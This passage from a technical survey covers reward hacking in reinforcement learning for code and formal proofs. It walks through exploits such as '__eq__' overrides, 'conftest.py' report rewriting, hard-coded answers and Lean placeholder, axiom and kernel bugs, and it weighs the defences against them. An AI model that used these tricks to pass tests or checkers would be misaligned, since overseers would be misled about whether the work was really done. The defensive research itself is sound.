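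A type checker does better against this exploit. If the task requires a function from strings to strings, MyPy rejects a program that returns an `AlwaysEqual` object, because that object is not a string. The scorer has to fix the signature, since a policy that chose its own could declare the return type as `Any`, and MyPy would then accept any return value. The scorer would also have to ban `cast`, which makes MyPy treat a value as whatever type the programmer names.

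Even then, a gap remains:

```python
class Answer(str):
    def __eq__(self, other: object) -> bool:
        return True

def solution(inp: str) -> str:
    return Answer("")
```

`Answer` is a subtype of `str`, so MyPy accepts an `Answer` wherever the declared type is `str`. Type systems allow this on purpose, because a subtype supports every operation of the original type. But the type of `__eq__` specifies only that it takes an object and returns a `bool`, so an `__eq__` that returns the wrong result still passes the type check. This trick does not work for functions that return `bool`, such as `is_prime`, because Python does not allow subclasses of `bool`.

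Converting the result to an ordinary string before comparing it does not fix the problem if the conversion happens in the same process, because an object can also define its own conversion to a string and return an `Answer` from it. The prompt in the AI Security Institute's environment lists `__str__`, `strip` and `split` among the methods to override.

Comparing plain data in a separate process prevents this exploit. The child process converts the result to text in a format such as JSON, which can represent strings, numbers and lists but not classes or methods. Python's JSON encoder raises an error on an `AlwaysEqual` object. It writes `Answer("")` as an empty string, without the `__eq__` method. The parent reads an ordinary string and compares it using Python's normal rule. Using Python's pickle format instead could carry the exploit into the parent, because pickle can rebuild objects of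 custom classes and run code while loading them.

The parent should also withhold the expected outputs from the child. A submission may still be able to forge the child's message, but forging it doesn't help if the message must contain the right answer.

### Rewriting the test report

The last of the three exploits lets the tests fail and changes the report. Pytest automatically loads a file named `conftest.py`, which programmers use for shared settings. If the policy may submit several files, it can include a `conftest.py` that replaces pytest's function for creating test reports. The replacement calls the original function and then changes the outcome to "passed".

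Rejecting any submitted file with that name has almost no downside, since solutions to programming puzzles don't need one. But the same code can go in the solution file, which also runs inside pytest's process, so the denylist would have to forbid access to pytest's internal modules too.

MyPy reports an error when a program assigns a new function to an existing method, as the published example does. It accepts the same change written with `setattr`, which takes the method's name as a string. Whether MyPy catches the change doesn't matter if the submission runs in a separate process from the one that decides whether the tests passed. The strict evaluator that Hu and colleagues built doesn't use pytest, so it never loads the file that makes the change.

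### What a match proves

Hu and colleagues count a submission as a hack only if a static detector finds one of the three mechanisms in its source code, the submission passes under pytest, and it fails under the strict evaluator. A match in the source code alone does not prove that an exploit earned the reward because, as they point out, the matching code might never run, have no effect, or be unnecessary because the solution is correct anyway. They inspected 400 of the submissions they counted as hacks by hand and confirmed every one.

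Hu and colleagues used the strict evaluator only to audit the training runs. If they had used it as the scorer, it would have blocked all three exploits without inspecting any source code. As with the GPU timers, repairing the scorer, where possible, is a better defence than static detection. A detector is still useful because it can reveal that a policy keeps attempting an exploit that no longer works.

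### AlphaEvolve's checks

AlphaEvolve is a Google system that improves a program by having language models propose changes and keeping the ones that score well. It searches for a better program and does not retrain the model, but an exploit in its scorer would still win the search. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends several defences to its users:

- Search the syntax tree for `sys`, `os`, `inspect`, `eval`, `exec`, `getattr` and `setattr`, and return no score if any of them appears.
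- Verify that the program is unchanged outside the block that AlphaEvolve may edit.
- Run the program twice on the same input and require identical outputs.
- Be suspicious of a program that finishes within microseconds, because it has probably hard-coded the answer.
- Keep the scoring code in a separate file that the language model cannot see.

The list of names is well chosen, because banning `os` and `sys` removes the usual ways of leaving the process, and banning `getattr` and `setattr` removes the easiest ways of reaching a function whose name is hidden in a string. But the list rejects a lot of legitimate code, since Python solutions to competitive programming problems often read input through `sys.stdin` or raise the recursion limit with `sys.setrecursionlimit`. The published list also omits other routes to the same functions, such as `importlib`, which can load a module from a name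 assembled at run time.

Adding more names would not make the list complete, because Python supports reflection, which lets a running program examine its own objects. The program can go from any value to its class, then to the root class that all others inherit from, and then to a list of every class loaded in the process. Some of those classes lead back to the modules that define them, including modules the program never imported. Every step uses ordinary attributes, and the starting value can be as harmless as an empty list.

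People who write sandboxes for Python know this problem well. django-moo, a server for text-based virtual worlds, lets players write small Python programs and gives them only an approved set of built-in functions. Its *Verb Sandbox Security Reference* calls `type` the most important function withheld, because `type` opens this route to every loaded class. AlphaEvolve's list does not include `type`. A denylist could ban it, along with every attribute whose name begins with two underscores, but it would also need to cover every other feature that can look up an attribute by name, including any added to the language later.

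Disabling functions at run time has the same weakness. Hugging Face hosts a copy of the scorer for HumanEval, a well-known set of Python problems. The scorer disables a list of functions to stop generated code from interfering with the tests, but according to a comment in the code, this guard is "NOT a security sandbox".

The alternative is to use a smaller language. Monty, an interpreter for Python code written by language models, has no operations that touch the host computer unless someone adds them. Pydantic's *Security Model* explains that the code therefore "cannot express" such an operation, however it is written. Similarly, the safe language for probabilistic programs has no `score` instruction to disguise. The drawback is that legitimate programs can't use the features the interpreter leaves out either.

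AlphaEvolve's other checks test behaviour, and they have exceptions too. Two runs of a legitimate randomised algorithm can give different outputs unless the scorer fixes the random seed, as Google Cloud also advises. A correct `is_prime` can finish within microseconds on a small number, and a program with hard-coded answers can avoid suspicion by running a pointless loop before it returns.

Static checks can also cover the scorer. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes a system in which language models write both the tasks and the reward scripts for agents that operate a computer. A scan rejects reward scripts that contain known bad patterns, such as setting `chart_verified = True` without checking the chart, or giving credit just because a file exists. The model that wrote the script then gets the name of the pattern and tries again. Pattern matching suits these scripts better than submissions from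 a policy in training, as long as the model isn't rewarded for getting weak scripts past the scan.

### Hard-coded answers

A program that looks up memorised answers, like the earlier `is_prime` example, has the right types and doesn't attack the test runner. It also passes in a separate process, because it returns the expected outputs. Hu and colleagues found that when their two Qwen models passed the strict evaluator, they did so mainly by hard-coding test cases.

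A rule that rejects any program containing a test's expected output as a constant would catch some hardcoded answers, but it would also reject honest programs. Many puzzles expect the answer "YES" or "NO", and an honest solution must contain both words. Honest programs also store constants in tables, such as the number of days in each month. A policy could evade the rule by storing each answer in two halves.

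A legitimate table differs from a list of memorised answers in how the program behaves on other inputs. By Rice's theorem, no static check can always determine that behaviour, but running the program on inputs the policy has not seen will often reveal it. Such hidden tests work less well if they are few or predictable. Test suites for repository tasks are often weak, and in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) found a patch for one such task that recognised the tests' random seeds and looked up its answers in a table.

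Some attacks on the scorer look just as innocent. Suppose the task is to add up a list of numbers, and the scorer calls the submission before it computes the expected answer from the same list:

```python
def solution(xs: list[int]) -> int:
    xs.clear()
    return 0
```

The function empties the list and returns 0. The scorer then adds up the empty list, gets 0, and marks the answer correct. Python programs often modify lists in place, so banning `clear` would be unreasonable. Giving the submission a copy of the list solves the problem, and a scorer that passes serialised inputs to a separate process does this automatically.

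### Judges and exploits that depend on meaning

An LLM judge can identify emptying the input as senseless, so it could catch some exploits that syntax rules miss. Results on TRACE, a test set of coding transcripts that Deshpande and colleagues built, suggest the limits of this approach. The set covers 54 categories of exploit, from modified tests to misuse of tools, and the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 63%.

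Deshpande and colleagues also measured how well a judge identified the type of exploit in transcripts it had classified correctly. Scores ranged from about 0.6 to 0.95 for exploits visible in the code's structure, such as changing a test or targeting specific test cases. They ranged from 0 to 0.4 for exploits that depend on context and intent, such as using leaked information. Human reviewers did well on both kinds.

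Labelling may explain part of the gap, because the judges did not see the list of categories and "style manipulation" is harder to guess than "test modification". Still, the result suggests that judges may not catch everything that syntax rules miss. The judges did best on exploits that leave visible traces in the code, which are also the easiest to write rules for. Hard-coded answers are a partial exception, because judges were good at identifying code that targets specific test cases, which syntax rules handle badly.

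The judges also often wrongly passed a hack if the user in the transcript had accepted it, or if the agent had openly admitted that its solution was poor. Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged an honest transcript but missed most of the hacks. A fail-open gate based on such a judge would rarely penalize honest work but would leave most exploits rewarded.

### Does learning one exploit lead to others?

A denylist contains the exploits its designers have seen. If a policy that learns those exploits also becomes more likely to use others, an incomplete list is more dangerous than it looks. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, provides some evidence. The group built a test bed of about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has a scorer vulnerable to it, and a secure scorer checks whether the program solves the problem.

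EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of 13 of 26 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, both Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B found about 35% of the unfamiliar ones. When the prompt did not ask, GPT-OSS used an exploit in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

For a model like GPT-OSS, a gate that blocks 13 exploits may not be enough if the policy has already learned them. But this experiment used direct training on examples, not reinforcement learning behind a gate. A gate present from the start might keep the policy from learning to hack. EleutherAI wants to study a closely related question, whether removing the easy exploits suppresses the difficult ones.

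Its attempts to produce hacking through reinforcement learning mostly failed. Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters were very slow to learn to hack unless the prompt asked them to. Many of the apparent hacks were honest programs with bugs that the vulnerable scorer's tests had missed. These results are hard to compare with the near-total hacking in other experiments, because those experiments described the exploits in the prompt or taught the model about them beforehand.

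### Adding the analysis to the reward

So far the static check has acted as a gate. Another approach is to turn the analyser's findings into a score and add it to the test score. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, did this in a system called REAL. Its reward for a program that runs is

$$R=\alpha\,r_{\text{quality}}+(1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{function}}$$

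where $r_{\text{quality}}$ is 1 if the analyser finds no problems and 0 otherwise, and $r_{\text{function}}$ is the fraction of unit tests passed. A program that does not run gets −1. REAL averages the two parts, so $\alpha$ is one half.

The formula was meant to improve code quality, not to stop attacks on the tests, and it would be a poor defence against them. If the test runner is vulnerable, an exploit that passes every test still earns 0.5 when the analyser flags it. A gate, which multiplies the two parts of the reward, would give that exploit nothing. But even a gate would not stop the `os._exit` exploit, which satisfies MyPy once it has type annotations and so would earn the full reward of 1 under either formula.

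Adding the scores also rewards code that does nothing. On a hard problem, an honest attempt might pass 30% of the tests and lack one type annotation, for a reward of 0.15. A function that has perfect annotations and always returns an empty string gets 0.5 even if it fails every test. Multiplying the scores would give both zero, which removes the incentive to write empty functions but also gives the policy no credit for the partial solution. That credit is what makes a graded score attractive, because it can guide a policy that rarely passes any tests.

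### When the policy trains only on the analyser

When the reward doesn't include a test score, a model can sometimes earn the most by writing nothing. In early experiments, Yao and colleagues found that a policy rewarded only for quality produced empty code or comments. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review of methods for improving generated code, lists other cases, including PurpCode, a security project whose models learned that "generating no code" is always secure.

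Yao and colleagues measured the effect with Qwen2.5-Coder models on a set of programming problems called APPS+. MyPy supplied the quality score.

| Reward used in training | 0.5B model: passes tests | 0.5B model: passes analysis | 7B model: passes tests | 7B model: passes analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 19.7% | 21.8% | 59.0% | 15.8% |
| Tests only | 25.0% | 17.3% | 66.7% | 15.0% |
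| Analysis only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 56.5% | 94.4% |
| Both | 30.6% | 95.6% | 66.7% | 92.3% |

The smallest model clearly learned to pass the analysis, which it did almost every time, but it solved fewer than a quarter as many problems as before. The 7-billion-parameter model lost very little ability under the same reward. It could already solve most of the problems, so adding annotations to its usual solutions may have been easier than abandoning them. With both rewards, neither model had to give up correctness for quality.

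Training on tests alone can also damage properties the tests do not measure. On a set of database tasks, the share of the 7B model's programs that passed a security analysis fell from 88% to 6% after training on tests alone. With the combined reward, that share reached 100%, and the share of correct programs was almost the same as with tests alone.

The detector that produced that 100% also supplied the reward, so the policy may have learned to avoid detection rather than to write secure code. One published example from the 0.5B model is reassuring. Early in training, the model pasted user input directly into a database query, which lets an attacker insert commands, but later it passed the input separately, which is the standard defence. An independent analyser or a human security review would provide better evidence.

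Passing a compiler is an even weaker goal. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) reports an experiment in which a policy wrote web applications and was rewarded by a compiler and ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript for likely mistakes. About 74% of the validation programs compiled, but the applications displayed a blank page. One program starts with a heading for a "Crop Rotation Planner" and then continues with meaningless repeated words. Adding an LLM judge that read the source code and rewarded progress on the task removed this behaviour.

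### Pylint as a substitute for tests

Some policies trained on an analyser do not collapse in this way. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) used Pylint, a Python analyser that looks for undefined names, unreachable code, unused variables and poor style. The reward was Pylint's score out of 10, divided by 10. They trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters using GRPO, then compared this reward with the fraction of tests passed. Two models write code from left to right, and two are diffusion models, which fill in masked text over many passes.

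The table shows the fraction of HumanEval problems that each model solved on its first attempt.

| Model | Before training | Pylint reward | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.884 | 0.854 | 0.915 |
| Seed-Coder | 0.848 | 0.854 | 0.848 |
| DiffuCoder | 0.652 | 0.677 | 0.591 |
| Dream-Coder | 0.701 | 0.738 | 0.683 |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that Pylint is a strong alternative to running tests. It is also faster, since running the tests roughly doubled the training time of the two left-to-right models. But the differences in accuracy are small. Seed-Coder's improvement amounts to one of HumanEval's 164 problems, and Dream-Coder's to six. Each model was trained only once with each reward, so some of the variation could be chance.

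It is unclear how much these policies learned to game Pylint's score. By default, Pylint subtracts points according to the number of problems per statement, and an error counts five times as much as a warning. A ten-statement program with one error scores 5 out of 10. Adding 40 harmless statements would raise the score to 9 without fixing the error. The two left-to-right models wrote longer responses under some of the more complex rewards, but their responses include reasoning as well as code, so the extra length is not evidence of padding. The Pylint reward stayed well below its maximum for every model, which suggests that none of them found a way to game it completely.

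When DiffuCoder was rewarded only for code that parsed, its HumanEval score fell from 0.652 to 0.494. Ouyang and colleagues suspect reward hacking, since a program can parse and still do nothing useful.

### Bandit and the cost of clean but broken code

Bandit is an analyser that searches Python code for security risks, such as calls to `eval` and weak encryption. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) gave Bandit a weight of 0.4 in the reward and a functional score the remaining 0.6. The functional score includes partial credit for code that parses, runs and prints something, even if it passes no tests.

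The pilot evaluated four versions of a small model on 20 prompts each. Bandit found no problems in any of the outputs, so all four versions had the same security score. The best version passed at least one test on one of the 20 prompts. The pilot therefore doesn't show whether the Bandit term made the code any safer.

The security measure is flawed because it evidently gave full marks to broken code, as a fail-open gate would. Only 45% of the programs from the version without reinforcement learning were valid Python, yet 100% counted as secure. The same pattern appears in a larger comparison of three models that Sijwali and Saha made before training. StarCoder2-7B had the highest security score, 99.7%, but only 20.2% of its programs were valid Python and 1.3% passed all their tests. DeepSeek-6.7B had the highest test pass rate, 14.3%, and the lowest security score.

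A simple change would be to give the security score only to programs that also pass some of the tests. The policy could then no longer earn that score with code that does not parse, but a program with hard-coded answers would still qualify.

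## Lean proofs: a type checker as the whole reward

Lean's type checker can serve as the whole reward when the task is to prove a theorem. In Lean a theorem is a type, and a term has that type only if it proves the theorem, so a term that passes the check has solved the task. Pylint and Bandit make poor rewards on their own because a program can satisfy them without solving its task.

Developers can therefore train models to write proofs using the checker's verdict as the entire reward, and these models have become very good. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks*, Leanstral 1.5 solves all of miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and 587 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, which come from a difficult undergraduate contest.

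### A theorem as a type

Here is a small theorem with its proof. It states that if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold.

```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The statement `P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P` is a type whose members are functions that take a proof of `P ∧ Q` and return a proof of `Q ∧ P`. The second line is a term, Lean's word for an expression that has a type. A proof of `P ∧ Q` is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q, so the function takes the pair `h` and returns its parts in reverse order. If a policy wrote `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` instead, it would supply a proof of P where the type requires a proof of Q, and Lean would report a type error.

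Larger statements follow the same pattern. A proof that $n+0=n$ for every natural number $n$ is a function that takes any $n$ and returns a proof for that $n$. Lean can check a proof of $2+2=4$ by calculating both sides and comparing the results.

In Lean, a false statement is a type with no terms. The simplest is `False`, and Lean has a function from `False` to every other statement. A term of type `False` would therefore prove every statement, so people who look for bugs in Lean try to construct one.

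### From source text to reward

Policies mostly write tactics, commands such as `simp` ("simplify") that build the term automatically. The kernel, a comparatively small part of Lean, then checks whether the finished term has the right type. The table shows the steps a submission goes through, from the problem to the reward.

| Stage | What happens | What the reward depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Someone translates the problem into Lean | The type means what the problem means |
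| Parsing and elaboration | Lean turns the text into a type and runs the tactics to build a term | Lean reads the statement as intended, and the submitted code does not tamper with the process |
| Kernel | Lean checks the term against the type | The kernel accepts no wrong term |
| Environment | Lean stores the accepted theorem | Every stored theorem has been through the kernel |
| Scorer | A program reads Lean's output and sets the reward | A missing or incomplete proof counts as a failure |

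Tactics can contain many mistakes without making a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks whatever term they produce. But a submission can define its own tactics, which are programs that run in the same process as the kernel, so they can interfere with the checker much as a PyMC program can interfere with SafePyMC.

### The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 exploit

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a family of models for writing Lean proofs, which DeepSeek released that year and trained partly with reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter version sometimes produced proofs that passed although a crucial step was missing.

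The trick relied on `apply?`, a tactic that searches Lean's library for a theorem that would finish the current step. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) explains how it worked. When `apply?` failed, it inserted a placeholder without logging an error. Lean normally warns about a placeholder when it stores the theorem, but the model's proofs also used lemmas about cardinals, Lean's general notion of the size of a set, and these caused a second error that stopped Lean before it reached the kernel. Lean printed neither an error nor a warning, so a scorer that looked for either would count the proof as a success.

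One of the proofs was for a Putnam problem about an $n \times n$ matrix with entries of 1 or −1 and mutually orthogonal rows. The task is to show that $ab\le n$ if some block of $a$ rows and $b$ columns contains only 1s. The model rewrote this inequality in terms of cardinals and then called `apply?`, leaving out the entire argument.

Searching the source for `sorry`, Lean's usual placeholder, would not find the gap because the word never appears. The tool lean4checker, which runs stored theorems through the kernel again, also missed the gap because Lean had never stored the theorem, as Jason Rute noted in Lean's Zulip Chat Archive (2025).

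*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) measured how much the exploit inflated the model's score on 659 PutnamBench problems. It compared ordinary sampling with a tree search that uses Lean's verdict to choose which proof plans to develop, then removed every proof that depended on a placeholder.

| Method and attempts per problem | Problems solved before the audit | After the audit |
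|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 32 attempts | 13 | 9 |
| Sampling, 128 attempts | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search, 32 attempts | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search, 128 attempts | 44 | 25 |

With ordinary sampling, quadrupling the number of attempts added one real solution and four false ones. The audit also reversed a comparison between models. With tree search and 128 attempts, DeepSeek's model appeared to solve 44 problems to Goedel-Prover-V2-8B's 36, but only 25 of its solutions were real. Vamshi and Yang found no false proofs from Goedel-Prover or from a third model, Kimina-Prover. Each PutnamBench figure comes from a single run, so the small differences are uncertain.

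The bug also affected Lean versions after 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek's report associated it with. Vamshi and Yang found that the exploit still worked in 4.15.0, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues state that the bug affected versions before 4.20.0, which contains the fix. These accounts don't establish when the bug first appeared.

The accounts also disagree about what Lean did with the theorem. Rute, like Ammanamanchi and colleagues, describes a theorem that Lean never stored, but the audit by Vamshi and Yang found stored theorems that depended on a placeholder. Different versions of Lean may have behaved differently. A fail-closed scorer would refuse reward in both cases, as long as it treats a missing theorem as a failure.

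These counts come from a trained model, so they don't prove that reinforcement learning taught it the exploit. That could have happened only if the scorer used in training had the same gap. Ammanamanchi and colleagues still conclude more generally that provers trained this way will exploit any loophole that raises their reward.

### Placeholders, axioms and compiled code

A policy can get a file past Lean without proving the theorem or exploiting a bug. The simplest way is to use `sorry`, which Lean accepts as a proof of anything, with a warning. Benchmark designers also often write `sorry` in the problem file where the proof should go. Lean then treats the theorem as established, so a policy may be able to prove it by citing it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the keyword `proof_wanted`, which states a theorem without making it available for use.

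An axiom has a similar effect. The line `axiom h : P` makes Lean assume P, and any later proof can use `h`. Lean permits axioms because mathematicians sometimes have good reasons to add them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran an automated check on ProverBench, DeepSeek's benchmark of 325 problems, and reported 199 unsound axioms or placeholders.

The tactic `native_decide` adds an axiom less visibly. The kernel can settle a statement such as "this large number is prime" by calculation, but slowly. `native_decide` compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it, and adds the answer as an axiom. The trusted base then includes the compiler and every library function that has a separate fast implementation.

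*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes an invalid proof built on a Lean function that extracts part of a string. When the starting position was extremely large, the function's logical definition returned an empty string, but its compiled version returned the whole original string. A short file could therefore prove that the same result was both empty and not empty, and derive Fermat's Last Theorem from the contradiction. The editor displayed the check marks that indicate a valid proof. The kernel was working correctly, since it had only accepted the axiom that `native_decide` supplied.

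A policy that writes the whole file can also change the theorem. It might add an assumption that makes the theorem easier to prove, or leave the theorem's text alone and redefine one of the symbols in it. The kernel then accepts a valid proof of a different theorem from the one requested.

### Auditing a proof

Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends accepting only the three standard axioms of Lean's logic. This excludes proofs that rely on `sorry`, added axioms or `native_decide`.

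A denylist would be less reliable even here. Proofs by `native_decide` used to depend on an axiom called `Lean.trustCompiler`, but *verify proof*, a documentation page from the prover company Axiom Math, notes that since Lean 4.29.0 each theorem gets its own axiom, with a name based on the theorem's. A denylist with only the old name would miss the new ones. Permitting them with a wildcard isn't safe either, because a policy could give an arbitrary axiom a matching name.

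The allowlist rejects some honest proofs. For instance, it rejects those that use the tactic `bv_decide`, which solves problems about fixed-length binary numbers, because the tactic also relies on compiled code. The Lean Language Reference describes `bv_decide` as generally trustworthy.

An axiom audit cannot tell whether the policy changed the theorem. It also assumes that every stored theorem went through the kernel, which a submission can circumvent with code that writes a theorem directly into Lean's environment. Lean's developers built comparator for such cases. As Reservoir's *Comparator* describes, it takes a trusted file containing the theorem and an untrusted file containing the proof, then does the following:

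1. It builds both files in a sandbox and exports the results in a plain format.
2. It verifies that the theorem, and every definition the theorem uses, is the same in both.
3. It verifies that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. It sends the exported proof through the kernel again, in a process that the submitted code cannot reach.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues doubt that comparator would deal with the `apply?` bug. Comparator's published steps suggest it would, because it looks for a particular theorem in the exported proof. It should find either no such theorem or one that depends on a forbidden axiom.

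Comparator protects less when the policy has to supply a definition as well as a proof. Suppose a task asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and the policy must define `Answer` and prove that the hypothesis holds if and only if `Answer` does. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a policy can define `Answer` as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator's documentation says that a person or another verifier must review such definitions.

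All this checking takes time, and *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster alternative, the `verify_proof` tool in Axiom Math's cloud service for Lean. The tool compares the theorem with a trusted statement, applies the axiom allowlist and rejects definitions marked `unsafe`, but it does not send stored theorems through the kernel again. Xin and colleagues ran it on 1,000 real requests alongside comparator and SafeVerify, which, according to Reservoir, does recheck stored theorems. All three tools ran on the same type of machine and handled four requests at a time.

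| Check | Placeholder or extra axiom | Changed theorem | Theorem stored without a kernel check | Median time | Proofs per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axiom audit alone | Rejects | Accepts | Can accept | Not measured | Not measured |
| AXLE's `verify_proof` | Rejects | Rejects | Can accept | 0.97 s | 0.43 |
| SafeVerify | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | 10.1 s | 0.107 |
| Comparator | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | 95.7 s | 0.026 |

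For a training step with 800 proofs, one such machine would need about 31 minutes with `verify_proof` and eight and a half hours with comparator. A designer could combine them by running comparator only on the proofs that AXLE accepts. AXLE accepted only about 6% of the requests, so this would add roughly half an hour, assuming those proofs take about as long to check as the rest.

AXLE and comparator agreed on all 938 requests for which comparator reached a verdict within ten minutes. But they accepted only 58 of these proofs, so at 95% confidence, up to 5% of AXLE's acceptances could be wrong. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that someone can deliberately construct a false proof that passes AXLE. Training a policy with AXLE as the reward would reward it for finding such a proof, whereas most users sending ordinary requests have no incentive to look for one.

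### Errors in the theorem

None of these tools can check whether the trusted statement correctly translates the problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined five Lean benchmarks in 13 published versions, with about 10,300 problems counting duplicates. Their automated checks produced 4,833 warnings and, in 398 cases, a formal certificate of the defect, such as a counterexample.

Many errors arise because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero. One problem is to prove that the set of numbers of the form $a^2+1$ is a proper subset of the set of numbers of the form $b^2-4b+5$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive whole numbers. This is true in ordinary arithmetic. In the Lean version, $b^2-4b$ is 0 for every $b$ from 1 to 4, so the second set no longer contains 2 and the theorem is false.

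Other statements are trivially true because their assumptions contradict each other. A problem from an earlier version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, concerns an infinite word that repeats every $N$ letters and has no shorter period. The Lean version assumed that no number below $N$, including 0, was a period. But shifting a word by zero letters never changes it, so 0 always counts as a period. No word satisfies the assumption, so a policy can prove the theorem without any combinatorics.

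A false theorem normally provides no training signal because every proof attempt fails. But if the checker has a gap, an exploit is the only way to earn reward on that problem, as in the Llama experiment with deliberately wrong tests. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B then solved three of the corrected versions and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two, though neither had solved any of the originals.

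Language models can help find such errors but raise many false alarms. On a test set of 92 problems, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

### Bugs in the kernel

In the summer of 2026, people using AI found several ways to make the kernel itself accept a proof of `False`. The table gives the release that first fixed each one.

| Fixed in | Flaw | Discovery | Checks that it did not defeat |
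|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | The kernel missed an invalid variable in one kind of definition | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | The kernel skipped a type check in some nested data types | Ramana Kumar, in an AI-assisted project | nanoda, an independent kernel, unless a proof also exploited a separate bug there |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Answers about equality depended on earlier questions | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | nanoda |
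| 4.33.1, 21 August | The kernel could mistake a proposition for ordinary data | Selsam, with internal models | Probably lean4lean, another independent kernel |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | A counter used in memory management could overflow | Selsam, with internal models | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda |

The bug fixed in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) required malicious code in the same process as the kernel. Such code already had simpler ways to make Lean accept a false proof, and comparator excludes it. The bug fixed in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) was more serious because it also got past comparator. It came to light when Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`. Lean's developers had a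 fix ready within an hour of his report, according to their own account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists a fix for another bug that could get past comparator.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) shows that the fixes for Selsam's three bugs shipped in August, although the Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) presents them as the main fixes of the September release.

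The equality bug came from the way the kernel saved and combined earlier results. To check types, the kernel must often calculate whether two expressions are equal. Its direct test never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes rejects equal ones. If the kernel had already found that A equals B and that B equals C, however, it would accept A and C as equal even where the direct test would reject them. Every accepted equality was still true, but the same check could now give different results at different times. A crafted file used this inconsistency to make the kernel build a computation rule that did not match its own type, which made `False` provable.

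The bug involving propositions was a fail-open check inside the kernel. Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it has to stop anyone from extracting data from a proof. Otherwise someone could put 0 in one proof and 1 in another, extract both, and prove that 0 equals 1. Before allowing an extraction, the kernel checked whether the value belonged to a proposition. If the calculation got stuck, the kernel treated the value as not belonging to one and allowed the extraction. The repaired kernel rejects the term instead.

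### What a second checker adds

The three bugs that Selsam reported need deliberately constructed input, and nothing in the release notes suggests that a policy found one during training. But a proof of `False` would be an ideal exploit, because the same few lines would earn full reward on every theorem. Models have now found such proofs when people asked them to look, and DeepSeek's prover benefited from a simpler bug without being prompted to look for one. An easy precaution is to include some statements known to be false in the training set. A correct checker will never accept a proof of one, so a single reward would reveal a fault.

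Kang and Kim (2026) point out in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* that a checker's soundness is a claim about every possible input, so no number of correct verdicts can establish it. They suggest keeping the checker's kernel small, proving it correct, or checking each proof again with an independent program.

Independent kernels for Lean already exist. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes one that can check all of Lean's main mathematical library and runs 20% to 50% slower than the original kernel. It is written in Lean, so one can prove theorems about the checker itself. Comparator can also run nanoda, another independent kernel, after the official one.

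If the reward requires both kernels to accept a proof, an exploit earns nothing unless it works on both. Proofs on which the kernels disagree are also worth keeping for an engineer to read, since at least one kernel must be wrong or unable to handle the proof.

This protection depends on how different the two kernels are. Kumar demonstrated a single proof that exploited both the nested-type bug in Lean and an unrelated bug in nanoda. For one of the bugs Selsam reported, a single flaw was enough, because nanoda accepted the same false proof as the official kernel. Because lean4lean is written in Lean, it would normally share the runtime that contained the memory bug. Both kernels also receive the same theorem, so a second kernel cannot help if that theorem is mistranslated, or is true but too weak to describe what a program should do.

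## Dafny programs: verified code and weak specifications

In Lean, a policy proves a theorem that someone has already stated. An ordinary Dafny program instead comes with a contract, and Dafny's built-in verifier tries to prove that the program meets the contract on every input. If the contract is weak, even a useless program can meet it.

### Contracts and how Dafny proves them

A contract has two parts. Preconditions, marked `requires`, state what must be true before a method runs, for example that a list is not empty. Postconditions, marked `ensures`, state what must be true when it finishes. This method counts the zeros in a list:

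```dafny
method CountZeros(a: seq<int>) returns (count: int)
  ensures count >= 0
{
  count := 0;
  for i := 0 to |a|
    invariant count >= 0
  {
    if a[i] == 0 { count := count + 1; }
  }
}
```

Dafny cannot run the loop on every possible list, so it relies on the invariant, a condition that holds before and after each pass through the loop. It has to prove three things:

1. The invariant holds before the loop starts.
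2. If the invariant holds before a pass, it still holds afterwards.
3. If the invariant holds when the loop ends, the postcondition holds too.

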